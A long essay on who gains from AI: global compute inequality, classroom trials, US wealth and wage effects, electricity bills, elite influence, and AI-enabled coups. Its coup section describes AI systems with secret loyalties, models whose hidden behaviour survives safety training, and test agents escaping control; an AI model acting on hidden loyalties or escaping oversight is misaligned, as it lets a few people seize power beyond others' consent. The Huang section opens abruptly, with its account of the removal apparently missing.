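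Compute is even more concentrated than AI use. The World Bank, quoted by CFR, found that high-income countries have 17% of the world's people and 77% of the capacity in data centres that rent space to customers. Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of that capacity. A nurse in a country with few data centres can still consult a chatbot that runs on a server abroad, but the lack of local capacity matters more for a start-up that has to pay for foreign compute in dollars, or for a government that needs its systems to keep working during a dispute.

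### Digital colonialism and cheap AI

Some critics argue that companies in rich countries take data and cheap labour from poor ones, use them to make products and sell the products back, much as colonial powers took cotton and sold cloth. They call this digital colonialism. Späth describes technology companies looking for new text and speech in Africa, Latin America and South Asia, now that they have used up most public data elsewhere. UNDP warns that developers often use Indigenous knowledge without consent or payment, and that governments may come to rely on foreign systems they can't inspect.

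The labour behind AI partly supports the charge. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI train a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour for the work.

The comparison with colonialism is weaker in other respects. Colonial powers ruled by force and could forbid local industry, whereas Kenya can regulate Sama, tax OpenAI or choose another model. Copying text also differs from taking cotton, because a Swahili newspaper still has its articles afterwards. The complaint about consent and payment remains valid, though, and a country with little bargaining power may gain little from being free to refuse.

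The main reply to the charge is that cheap AI could help poor countries most, because they are short of the experts it can partly replace. A chatbot's medical advice may help someone who can't see a doctor much more than someone who can see one tomorrow. UNDP cites flood forecasts in north-east India that have become twice as accurate. Foreign ownership need not prevent such benefits. Cerutti and colleagues give Kenya's M-Pesa as an example of a poor country skipping a stage of development. It let millions of people without bank accounts send money by phone, and Safaricom, the company that ran it, was partly owned by Britain's Vodafone.

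The trial in Sierra Leone is some of the best evidence for this view. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a randomized trial in 48 mathematics classrooms across 12 schools, with 1,763 students aged roughly 12 to 15. Teachers in half of the classrooms were assigned to use Gemini's Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, while the rest taught as usual. Guided Learning leads students through a problem rather than simply giving the answer. Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the Gemini classrooms, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile.

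Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure is so large for eight weeks partly because typical progress there is slow, at an implied 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year. The estimate is also uncertain, since the reported *p*-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. The true effect could therefore be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google tested its own product, though it registered the design in advance. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from that of using computers or of a new routine.

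*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto for about 35 minutes. On a test taken without ChatGPT, students who had studied with it did no better than those who could only browse the web. They also attempted fewer practice questions. The lesson was far shorter than the course in Sierra Leone, and no teacher led it. Teachers may be an important part of what made Gemini useful. If so, it would help least in schools that can't find teachers.

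In the Sierra Leone trial, the students who were already strongest gained most. A tutor like this could therefore raise a poor country's average while leaving its weakest students further behind their classmates. It would narrow the gap with rich countries only if students in rich countries gained less from the same tool, which the trial did not test.

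## Who gains inside the United States

Most estimates of how AI's gains divide between countries put the United States near the top, but a national average is a poor guide to how a typical American household fares. State power is the government's ability to defend the country and influence other countries. National income is the total that residents earn. Household welfare is how well people live, including their safety, their free time and the free services that income figures leave out.

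AI can make a country richer and better armed while leaving most of its households with less money. In a hypothetical country of ten households, nine earn $60,000 a year each and the tenth earns $460,000, for a national income of $1 million. The government takes a fifth of that in tax and spends it all on defence. AI then raises national income by 10%. The tenth household, which owns the AI company, gains $109,000, while the other nine each lose $1,000 as wages fall. The defence budget grows from $200,000 to $220,000.

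How closely the United States resembles this country depends on who owns the companies, what happens to wages and bills, and how much people gain from using AI.

### Profits and share prices

Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Of every $100 customers paid, about $25 covered the cost of the products, and much of that went to suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea. Another $8 paid for research, sales and administration, and about $11 went to tax and other items. The remaining $56 belonged to shareholders.

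Shareholders receive little of Nvidia's profit as cash. Someone with 100 shares had a claim on $270 of the quarter's profit but will receive a dividend of only $25 in December. Nvidia keeps some of the rest and uses some to buy back its own shares, which tends to raise the price of the remaining ones. Shareholders therefore gain mainly through the share price.

At Anthropic, the owners' gain depends entirely on the share price, because the company is still unprofitable under standard accounting rules. Its initial public offering on 19 November raised $81 billion at $83 a share. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares. Nearly all the money will therefore go towards the company's spending, which includes commitments of $900 billion for computing power and infrastructure. The existing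 owners got rich because the market put a high price on the shares they kept.

Many of those owners work for the company. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, values the staff's options and other equity at more than $270 billion, based on the first day's closing price of $97.17. He cites estimates that nearly all of Anthropic's approximately 5,300 employees became millionaires and that 600 early employees now hold more than $100 million each. The seven founders have more than $20 billion each.

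Early investors also did very well. Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's venture capital firm, invested $435 million and now has a stake worth around $7 billion. Most small investors could not buy until trading opened at $111.50, and anyone who paid that price was down 13% by the end of the day. But many Americans already owned a little of Anthropic without knowing it, because almost every American index fund holds Google and Amazon. Earlier in 2026, Google held 14% of Anthropic and Amazon held 7.8%, according to The Edge Singapore.

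### Tracing a trillion dollars

If the value of American AI companies rose by $1 trillion, foreigners would gain about $180 billion, because they owned 18% of American shares in June 2025, according to a U.S. Treasury survey. They have bought more since, including a record $425.6 billion of shares and funds in the second quarter of 2026 (Peck, 2026, *Foreign investors are loving the U.S. stock market*). That is less than half a percent of a market worth about $110 trillion, so it has probably not changed the foreign share much.

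The other $820 billion would go to Americans. In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of households held 50.9% of household-owned shares and mutual funds and the poorer half held 0.6%, according to Federal Reserve estimates reported in International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). The next richest 9% held $24 trillion, or about 37%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 90th to 99th* (2026). The table applies these percentages to the $820 billion and assumes 134 million households.

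| Who gains | Share of household-held equities | Part of the $1 trillion | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign holders | – | $180 billion | – |
| Richest 1% | 50.9% | $417 billion | $311,000 |
| Next 9% | 37.2% | $305 billion | $25,000 |
| Next 40% | 11.4% | $93 billion | $1,700 |
| Poorer half | 0.6% | $5 billion | $71 |

The richest tenth of American households would get $722 billion, or about $54,000 each. Foreigners would get nearly twice as much as the other nine tenths of Americans combined.

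The calculation assumes that Americans own AI companies in the same proportions as they own companies in general. That may understate how concentrated ownership is, since founders, staff and venture funds own a much larger share of Anthropic than of an old bank. But *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026) notes that the Federal Reserve's category includes privately held companies. The shares of a listed company such as Nvidia could therefore be more widely spread than the average.

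The figure for the poorer half is also uncertain. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Bottom* (2026), as published in June, put it at 1.1% for the first quarter. The Fed has since revised its estimates, so the drop to 0.6% probably doesn't mean that these families sold half their shares. At 1.1%, each family would gain $135 instead of $71.

This concentration predates the AI boom. Households between the 50th and 90th wealth percentiles held 21.2% of shares in 2002, 12.4% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and 11.6% in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the 50th* (2026). But rising share prices add more to the wealth of people who already own many shares. According to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026), three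 years of stock market gains are the main reason wealth inequality has started to grow again.

Some of the money would reach other people when shareholders spend it, though probably not much. Households spend about 2.6 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, according to research cited in Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). The $820 billion would therefore add about $21 billion to spending, or 0.1% of Americans' annual consumption. The gains can also vanish. By Econbrowser's estimate, share wealth fell by about $3 trillion in one week in early November, three times the rise in this example.

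### Jobs

Wages matter much more than shares to most households. Duprey reports that Americans earned wages and salaries at an annual rate of $13.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. If AI reduced that by 1%, workers would lose $135 billion every year. The trillion-dollar rise in share values would give the poorer nine tenths of households a one-time gain of about $98 billion.

The best-known evidence of harm concerns people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used payroll records for millions of workers. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 13% below that of their peers, while employment of older people in the same occupations had held up. In August 2026 the same researchers put the gap at 19%.

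Some of these young people have taken other jobs, perhaps worse ones, so a gap of 19% doesn't mean that 19% of them have no work. Losing the first step of a career can still reduce earnings for a long time. The economists Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who left college in a recession earned less for about ten years.

The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic could also explain part of the gap. The 2025 study accounted for some of this by comparing workers at the same company, and it found a similar pattern when it excluded technology firms. These results make AI a likely cause, but they don't rule out every other difference between exposed and unexposed jobs.

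Studies of the whole workforce have found much smaller effects. The Yale Budget Lab and Brookings reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's release. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records. Their *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found no effect of chatbots on average pay or hours, and ruled out changes of more than about 2%. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues agree about the broad picture in their 2026 study, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

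Both findings can be true, because a large effect on a small group nearly disappears in an average. If young workers in the most exposed jobs are 2% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their employment reduces total employment by only about 0.4%. The Danish data also end in 2024, before agents could do hours of programming alone. So far AI seems to have hurt some beginners without reducing overall employment, but it could still do so later.

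### Electricity bills

Data centres can push household electricity bills up or down. A grid has large fixed costs, such as wires and substations, and a new customer who helps pay for them lowers everyone else's share. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024. They looked at all growth in demand, so their result doesn't isolate data centres. It also comes from years when many states had spare capacity.

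Once spare capacity runs out, new demand raises the price for everybody. The clearest case is PJM, the grid that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the auction for the year starting in June 2025 as if there were no data centres, existing or forecast, and found that they accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost.

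Utilities pass these costs on to their customers. If households paid a third of the $9.3 billion, and PJM serves about 27 million of them, each would pay roughly $115 a year, or nearly $10 a month. For a family in the poorer half, the $71 from a trillion-dollar rise in AI shares would cover about seven months of that. (AI companies have gained several trillion dollars since 2022, but the bill arrives every month.)

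In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the legislature's audit commission concluded in 2024 that households were not yet subsidising the centres. But it expected growing demand to add between $14 and $37 a month to a typical bill from Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, by 2040.

Regulators partly decide who pays. In 2025, Ohio approved a rule requiring large new data centres served by the utility AEP to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. This protects other customers if a company asks for new power lines and then abandons the project. The rule does not limit the auction price, which rises when demand outgrows supply, so households also need new power stations to open quickly.

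### What users gain

A free chatbot adds almost nothing to national income, but people may value it highly. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson tried to measure this value by offering Americans different sums to give up generative AI for a month. They reported in an August 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article that the average user wanted $98. For about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year.

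This is the best argument against the claim that only owners gain. Even if a poorer household with one regular user valued AI at only a quarter of the average, it would gain about $300 a year, more than four times its one-off gain from the trillion dollars. The models have also improved a great deal since the survey.

The estimate probably overstates the benefit to society in one way. A job applicant may want $98 to give up a chatbot mainly because the other applicants have one, and if everybody gave it up together, nobody would fall behind. AI is also cheap partly because investors have been funding services that lose money. Companies could raise prices later, though free open-weight models limit how much.

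The benefit to users is a better argument for AI than for American dominance, because people can use foreign models too. Americans would lose some of that benefit only if foreign models were worse, more expensive or unsafe to rely on. Profits, gains in share value and tax revenue depend much more on the companies being American, and the profits and share gains go mainly to the rich.

### Pensions, taxes and security

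Defenders of the present arrangement point out that the Federal Reserve's share figures leave out much of what people save for retirement. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026) describes the richest tenth's 88% as a share of the stocks held outside retirement accounts. Only 19% of families owned shares directly in 2025, according to *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026), but many more own them through a pension plan. *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (Axios, 2026) also argues that the AI rally is enriching Americans more than usual, because a record 33% of household wealth was in shares at the end of 2025. But that figure is an average, and most of it comes from the rich households that own most of the shares.

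Pensions are more evenly spread than shares. Households between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of wealth own about 26% of household-held shares but only 10.6% of the savings in individual workplace accounts such as the 401(k), according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026). They hold 5.0% of traditional pensions, which promise a set income, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the 99th to 99.9th* (2026).

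Counting pensions raises the estimated gain more for the middle of the distribution than for the bottom. If 30% of the Americans' $820 billion went through pension plans and the poorer half owned 5% of those plans, the poorer half's average gain would rise from $71 to about $230. A traditional pension may not pass on even that much, because a retired teacher gets the promised income whether shares rise or fall. The gain goes first to the employer, or to the taxpayers who would otherwise have to top up the fund.

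Tax could spread the gains further. American shareholders owe no tax on a rise in the value of their shares until they sell, and heirs owe no income tax on gains made before the owner's death. Shares received as pay, however, are taxed without waiting for a sale. Excluding options, Anthropic's staff held equity equivalent to about 1.1 billion shares, worth $91 billion at the offer price. If the government taxed all of it as pay at the top federal rate of 37%, it would collect about $34 billion, or $250 for each American household. Whether those households benefit depends on what Congress does with the money.

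Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that the company is putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. But the donors choose where the money goes, and little of it may reach American households. If the founders sold their pledged shares and kept the money, they could owe up to about $27 billion in federal tax.

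Security is different from all of these, because protecting one family takes nothing away from another. If AI helps to prevent a war or stop an attack on the power grid, a cleaner benefits as much as a shareholder, without having to own anything or wait for Congress to share out the gains. This is the strongest reason why most Americans might gain from a national lead even if their incomes don't rise.

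How much safer a lead in AI makes Americans depends on how the government uses it. Better defences against cyberattacks almost certainly make them safer. A larger lead over China might deter an attack, but a race to get it could lead both countries to cut corners on safety, which would endanger everyone, including people who own no shares.

### Proposals for sharing the gains

Pensions, taxes and electricity prices depend heavily on policy, which could also give more people a stake in AI companies. Congress made a start with a 2025 law that gives $1,000 to each American child born between 2025 and 2028, in an account invested in a fund of American shares. This gives newborns in poor families a stake that their parents may not have, but it is tiny. If AI companies gained $1 trillion in value, each $1,000 would grow by between $10 and $20.

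Sam Altman proposed a much larger scheme in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Companies above a certain size would pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into an American Equity Fund, and every adult would receive an equal payment. He also proposed a land tax, but the company tax alone would raise $25 billion a year on $1 trillion of company value, or about $94 for each of 267 million adults. A poorer household with two adults would get more in one year than the $71 it gains from its own shares. Foreign shareholders would bear nearly a fifth of the cost.

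A company such as Anthropic could pay in shares without having made a profit. The payments would also rise and fall with the success of AI companies, so they would grow most if AI replaced many workers and profits soared. But existing owners would lose 2.5% of their stake every year, so someone who started with 10% of a company would have about 7.8% after ten years. Investors would therefore pay less for shares in new companies, and some founders might base their companies abroad. A lower rate would reduce both problems, but at 1% the payment on $1 trillion would be only about $37 per adult.

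## Global elites and concentrated power

Altman's fund would need an act of Congress, and the people who would pay for it have much better access to Congress than most of those who would benefit. Critics of AI dominance often call such people "global elites". An elite is a group of people whose positions give them far more control than others over wealth, firms or government. In AI, they include founders with voting control, large shareholders, the heads of sovereign funds (which invest a state's money) and senior officials. The sociologist C. Wright Mills defined the American elite similarly in *The Power Elite* (1956), as the people who held the top posts in business, the armed forces and government.

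Defining "global elites" by the positions people hold does not imply that they are united or secretive. Most of them appear in company filings and on government websites, and many are opponents. Elon Musk has sued OpenAI, for example, and Anthropic wants to stop the chip sales to China that Nvidia wants to make. Other people use the term to mean a united group that secretly directs world events, and antisemites have told versions of that story about Jews for more than a century.

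### Owning a company and controlling it

Founders can control an AI company without owning most of it. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders gets a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. The founders own roughly 9% of Anthropic, judging by the value of the shares they have pledged to donate.

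An Anthropic filing projected that Amazon and Google would own 14.7% and 13.7% of the company, generally without votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, has about 60% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares, the investor site Webull reports. Jensen Huang has no such voting control at Nvidia, where he owns about 3.61% of the shares, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

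| Owner | Share of the company | Share of ordinary votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | about 9% | at least 50.1% |
| Amazon, in Anthropic | 14.7% | generally none |
| Google, in Anthropic | 13.7% | generally none |
| Mark Zuckerberg, in Meta | about 13% | about 60% |
| Jensen Huang, in Nvidia | 3.6% | about 3.6% |

Votes are only one source of control. A trust, not the founders, elects most of Anthropic's board, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Amazon and Google have influence without votes because they sell Anthropic computing power and bring it customers. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, EconoTimes reports. Owners also don't always help the companies they own. Amazon researchers wrote the report that led the US government to make Anthropic withdraw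 two models in June.

### Abu Dhabi's stake in Anthropic

Some of the owners are foreign governments. Qatar's sovereign fund was a "significant" investor in Anthropic in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). Abu Dhabi's investment firm MGX has stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). He is the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi as well, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026).

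Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that Abu Dhabi's MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic shares when they began trading in November. Foreign investors generally owe no American tax on profits from selling shares, so the US government would collect almost none of this. The gain equals about $20,000 for each of the Emirates' roughly one million citizens, but Abu Dhabi's rulers decide who benefits, and ordinary Emiratis have little say.

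The United States also benefits from MGX's investment in Anthropic. MGX helped lead a $30 billion funding round for the company and joined another of $65 billion, which helped it buy computing power. That capital probably mattered more before Anthropic's public offering, since American and other investors have been very willing to buy the shares.

MGX's stake in Anthropic seems to give it little control. The founders can outvote all other shareholders combined on ordinary matters, and the US government decides who abroad may use the company's models. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreigners, Emirati users lost access too, even though their government's fund owned part of the company. An American lead in AI therefore benefits both countries, but the fund's benefit is financial, and most of the power goes to the United States.

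This arrangement works for the United States only if foreign money doesn't influence how Washington uses its power. Abu Dhabi wants American chips as well as profits. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 are leading Stargate UAE, a large data centre project there, according to EnterpriseAM. In May 2025 the public learned that MGX would invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company part-owned by Trump's family. About two weeks later, Trump announced an agreement to give the Emirates far more access to advanced chips. *The New York Times* examined both deals and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other. Still, a president with a private interest in a foreign investor's business has a reason to be generous that is unrelated to national security.

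In a July 2025 message to staff, published by *WIRED*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that Gulf investment would probably enrich "dictators". He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The year before, he had proposed that a coalition of democracies lead in AI.

### From wealth to influence

The fear that wealth will buy political power has four premises:

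1. AI makes a small group of people extremely rich.
2. They can turn some of that wealth into political influence.
3. Their influence changes laws and regulations.
4. Those rules protect their wealth, which lets them buy more influence.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao broadens this argument by comparing leading AI companies to colonial empires. Like critics of digital colonialism, she complains about the companies' use of data and cheap labour. She adds that the companies say they must win because a worse empire would take their place if they didn't. They also employ or fund many of the researchers who might assess their claims, which Hao compares to a world in which oil companies paid most climate scientists. If she is right, a company can influence laws without giving politicians money, because officials who want expert advice have few independent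 people to ask.

The first premise is well supported, since the profits and share gains from AI already go mostly to rich households. The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the second is plausible. Suppose a rule would cost one company $5 billion a year and save each of 134 million American households $37. Making the rule 10 percentage points less likely to pass is worth $500 million to the company, so it can sensibly spend $100 million on trying. The same change costs each household an expected $3.70, which is too little for almost anyone to write to a senator about.

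The third premise is harder to test. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policies with opinion polls and found that the views of affluent people and business groups affected what the government did, while those of average citizens had almost no independent effect. But middle-income and affluent Americans agreed about roughly 90% of the proposals. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien examined the proposals on which the two groups disagreed and found that the affluent got their way only 53% of the time. Both studies define "affluent" as about the 90th percentile of income, so they show little about how much influence billionaires have.

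The evidence that AI companies can change the details of laws is more direct. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation, and that some of its proposed changes appeared in the text that the European Parliament approved. OpenAI may not have caused those changes, because other companies and several governments wanted similar ones.

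Wealth seems to have less political influence when voters are paying attention. The side AI companies funded lost some of the most visible races in the 2026 midterms, and the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws that much of the industry wanted. The argument that wealth shapes AI policy is therefore most convincing for technical rules that get little public attention but can be worth billions, such as exemptions from export licences or the definition of a covered model.

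### Rulers who need fewer people

Another argument doesn't depend on money. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought. It runs as follows:

1. Rulers, and people who want to seize power, need many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and workers.
2. Those people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do.
3. AI will become able to do most of their work.
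4. The AI will obey a few people at the top.
5. Those few could then take or keep power without anyone else's consent.

Much historical evidence supports the first two premises. In August 1991, a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite commandos balked at storming the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin led the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days. An army of machines built to follow orders might have carried out the assault.

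A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose each person who knows about a plot has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 200 people then has only about a 2% chance of staying secret (0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02). If it needs ten people and many AI agents, its chance of staying secret is about 82%.

Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

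- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him, perhaps by arguing that a clear chain of command requires it.
- **Secret loyalty.** A company's leaders could train a model to serve them while it appears normal. An army might buy military robots that pass every test and later take part in a coup.
- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could be the only people able to use AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

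The technology for the first of these doesn't exist yet. Software can replace tax clerks sooner than robots can replace infantrymen, and a government would need years to build enough robots to control a large country. Secret loyalty has more experimental support, since researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have trained a model whose hidden behaviour survived ordinary safety training. Exclusive access already exists in a mild form, because laboratories have unreleased models and the government gets early access to some new ones, but there is no evidence that anyone has used it to gain power illegally.

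The weakest premise is that the AI will obey. OpenAI could not keep its own test agents under control in July 2026, and a general planning a coup would have good reason to fear the same problem. But researchers are trying to make AI more obedient. Success would reduce the danger that people lose control of AI, but it would also make AI more useful to someone who wants to control other people. How much it would help a coup depends on whether the AI also refuses illegal orders from the person in charge.

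The need for workers limits rulers too, because a government that relies on their taxes has to listen to them, at least a little. Oil is a rough comparison, since it can give a government plenty of revenue without much taxation. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later followed countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions a country has when the new wealth arrives seem to matter a great deal.

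### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and his colleagues want developers to set rules against using AI to seize power, check their models for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several independent groups. They argue that governments should limit how officials use advanced AI, supervise the laboratories more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's AI systems, a traitor inside one of them would control only a third of the force.

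Anthropic has adopted a version of the first safeguard. Its constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It explains that such plots have historically needed many people's cooperation and asks Claude to act as one of the people who might refuse. The rule is sensible, but outsiders can't easily confirm that training has made Claude follow it, especially in versions the public never uses.

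Developers may also face retaliation for refusing a government. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department began when the company would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that a federal court ruled in August that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation. The ruling protected Anthropic, but it took six months, and few small suppliers could afford to wait that long.

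Relying on companies to limit how armies use AI is uncomfortable. Voters did not choose Anthropic's founders, and an executive who can forbid an army to use a tool has a kind of power that Hao and other critics worry about. Laws that set the same limits for every supplier would be better, since no minister or founder could remove them alone.

### Disagreement, regulators and courts

One objection to both arguments is that the elite is divided. In the 2026 elections, a network funded by OpenAI's president spent against a candidate supported by an Anthropic-backed network. When companies want opposite rules, they partly cancel each other's influence. This division helps the public less on issues where the companies agree, as when OpenAI and Google both asked the White House in 2025 to protect their ability to train models on copyrighted works.

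Governments also constrain the companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, arguing that the company's poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). These actions are evidence that AI companies have not completely captured the government.

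California's suit is better evidence of an independent check than the FTC's inquiry, because the state doesn't answer to Trump or to OpenAI's investors, and a court will decide the case. The FTC is less independent of the White House. Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and a president who can dismiss regulators can use an investigation to punish a company he dislikes. The FTC may have good reasons for its inquiry, but the inquiry is evidence only of the federal government's power over AI companies, not of any check on that power.

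### The removal and return of Jensen Huang

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has been suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China.

Five days later Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Trump had already begun saying he wanted Huang back. *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that Trump decided to help despite concerns from his own national security agencies, and asked Vice President Vance to work with Huang and the board. The board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang on 23 November. Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them" (Gioino, *'Totally involved'*, 2026).

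Nvidia openly acknowledged the government's role, saying that "input from senior levels" of the government had made it confident that Huang posed no national security risk. Mollman (2026) points out in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that the company did not name the officials or describe their evidence. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether intelligence officers had cleared Huang or political advisers had simply told the board what the president wanted.

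One explanation is that Nvidia has become too important for the government to leave alone. Huang's departure had helped push the stock market into a correction, a fall of at least 10%, and Trump feared that a Chinese company might hire him. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 4.7% on the day Huang returned. The rise helped ordinary people with pension savings as well as the rich. The episode fits AI Now's warning about companies that become too important to fail, since Trump treated even Nvidia's choice of chief executive as a national interest.

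Trump also had a personal interest. At the end of 2025 he held Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million, and a 34% rise like the one on 23 November would add roughly $4 million to $20 million to a holding of that size. The White House says that outside managers run his investments without his involvement, and Gioino notes that Trump's disclosures contain no evidence that he directed any trades. But he could know what he owned even if he didn't choose it, and federal conflict-of-interest rules don't formally bind a president. Huang had also given generously to Trump's White House ballroom project.

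The federal government has a financial interest as well. It negotiated a 15% share of Nvidia's revenue from older chips sold to China, and a 25% share for the more powerful H200. The same government is investigating whether Nvidia's customers broke the law. It also decides whether Nvidia gets its export licences, and it gives up potential revenue when it refuses one.

Nvidia and the government may have become dependent on each other. Trump needs a rising stock market, and Huang needs export licences and now owes Trump a large favour. But none of this proves that Nvidia controls the government. Huang could not keep his job with 3.6% of the shares, and he needed a president's help to get it back.

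Like Nvidia's board, OpenAI's removed a celebrated chief executive and could not make the decision last. It dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back five days later. Employees and investors forced the reversal, with nearly all of the staff threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. In Nvidia's case, the head of state took credit for the reversal.

Huang still faces some checks. Nvidia's independent directors have promised to finish their investigation, and the company has created a committee on national security and export controls. Members of both parties criticised Trump's intervention, and Congress questioned Huang at the start of December. The directors' inquiry will be a good test of the company's independence, because they would find it very hard to remove Huang a second time.

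### Whether a Chinese lead would concentrate power less

People who dislike this closeness between companies and the state would probably not prefer China's version. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped Ant from selling about $35 billion of shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. Ma then largely disappeared from public view for months. The episode suggests that wealth protects people less in China than in America, because the Communist Party can ruin a billionaire who challenges it.

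That weakens the argument about wealth for China but strengthens the argument about consent. An American president who tried to rule through obedient machines would face courts, state governments, a free press and elections, however imperfect. Xi faces no independent court or competitive election, and in 2018 the legislature removed the limit on his terms as president. If AI replaced many of the officials and soldiers whose cooperation he needs, few other checks on him would remain. A Chinese lead in AI would mainly transfer power from company owners to party leaders.

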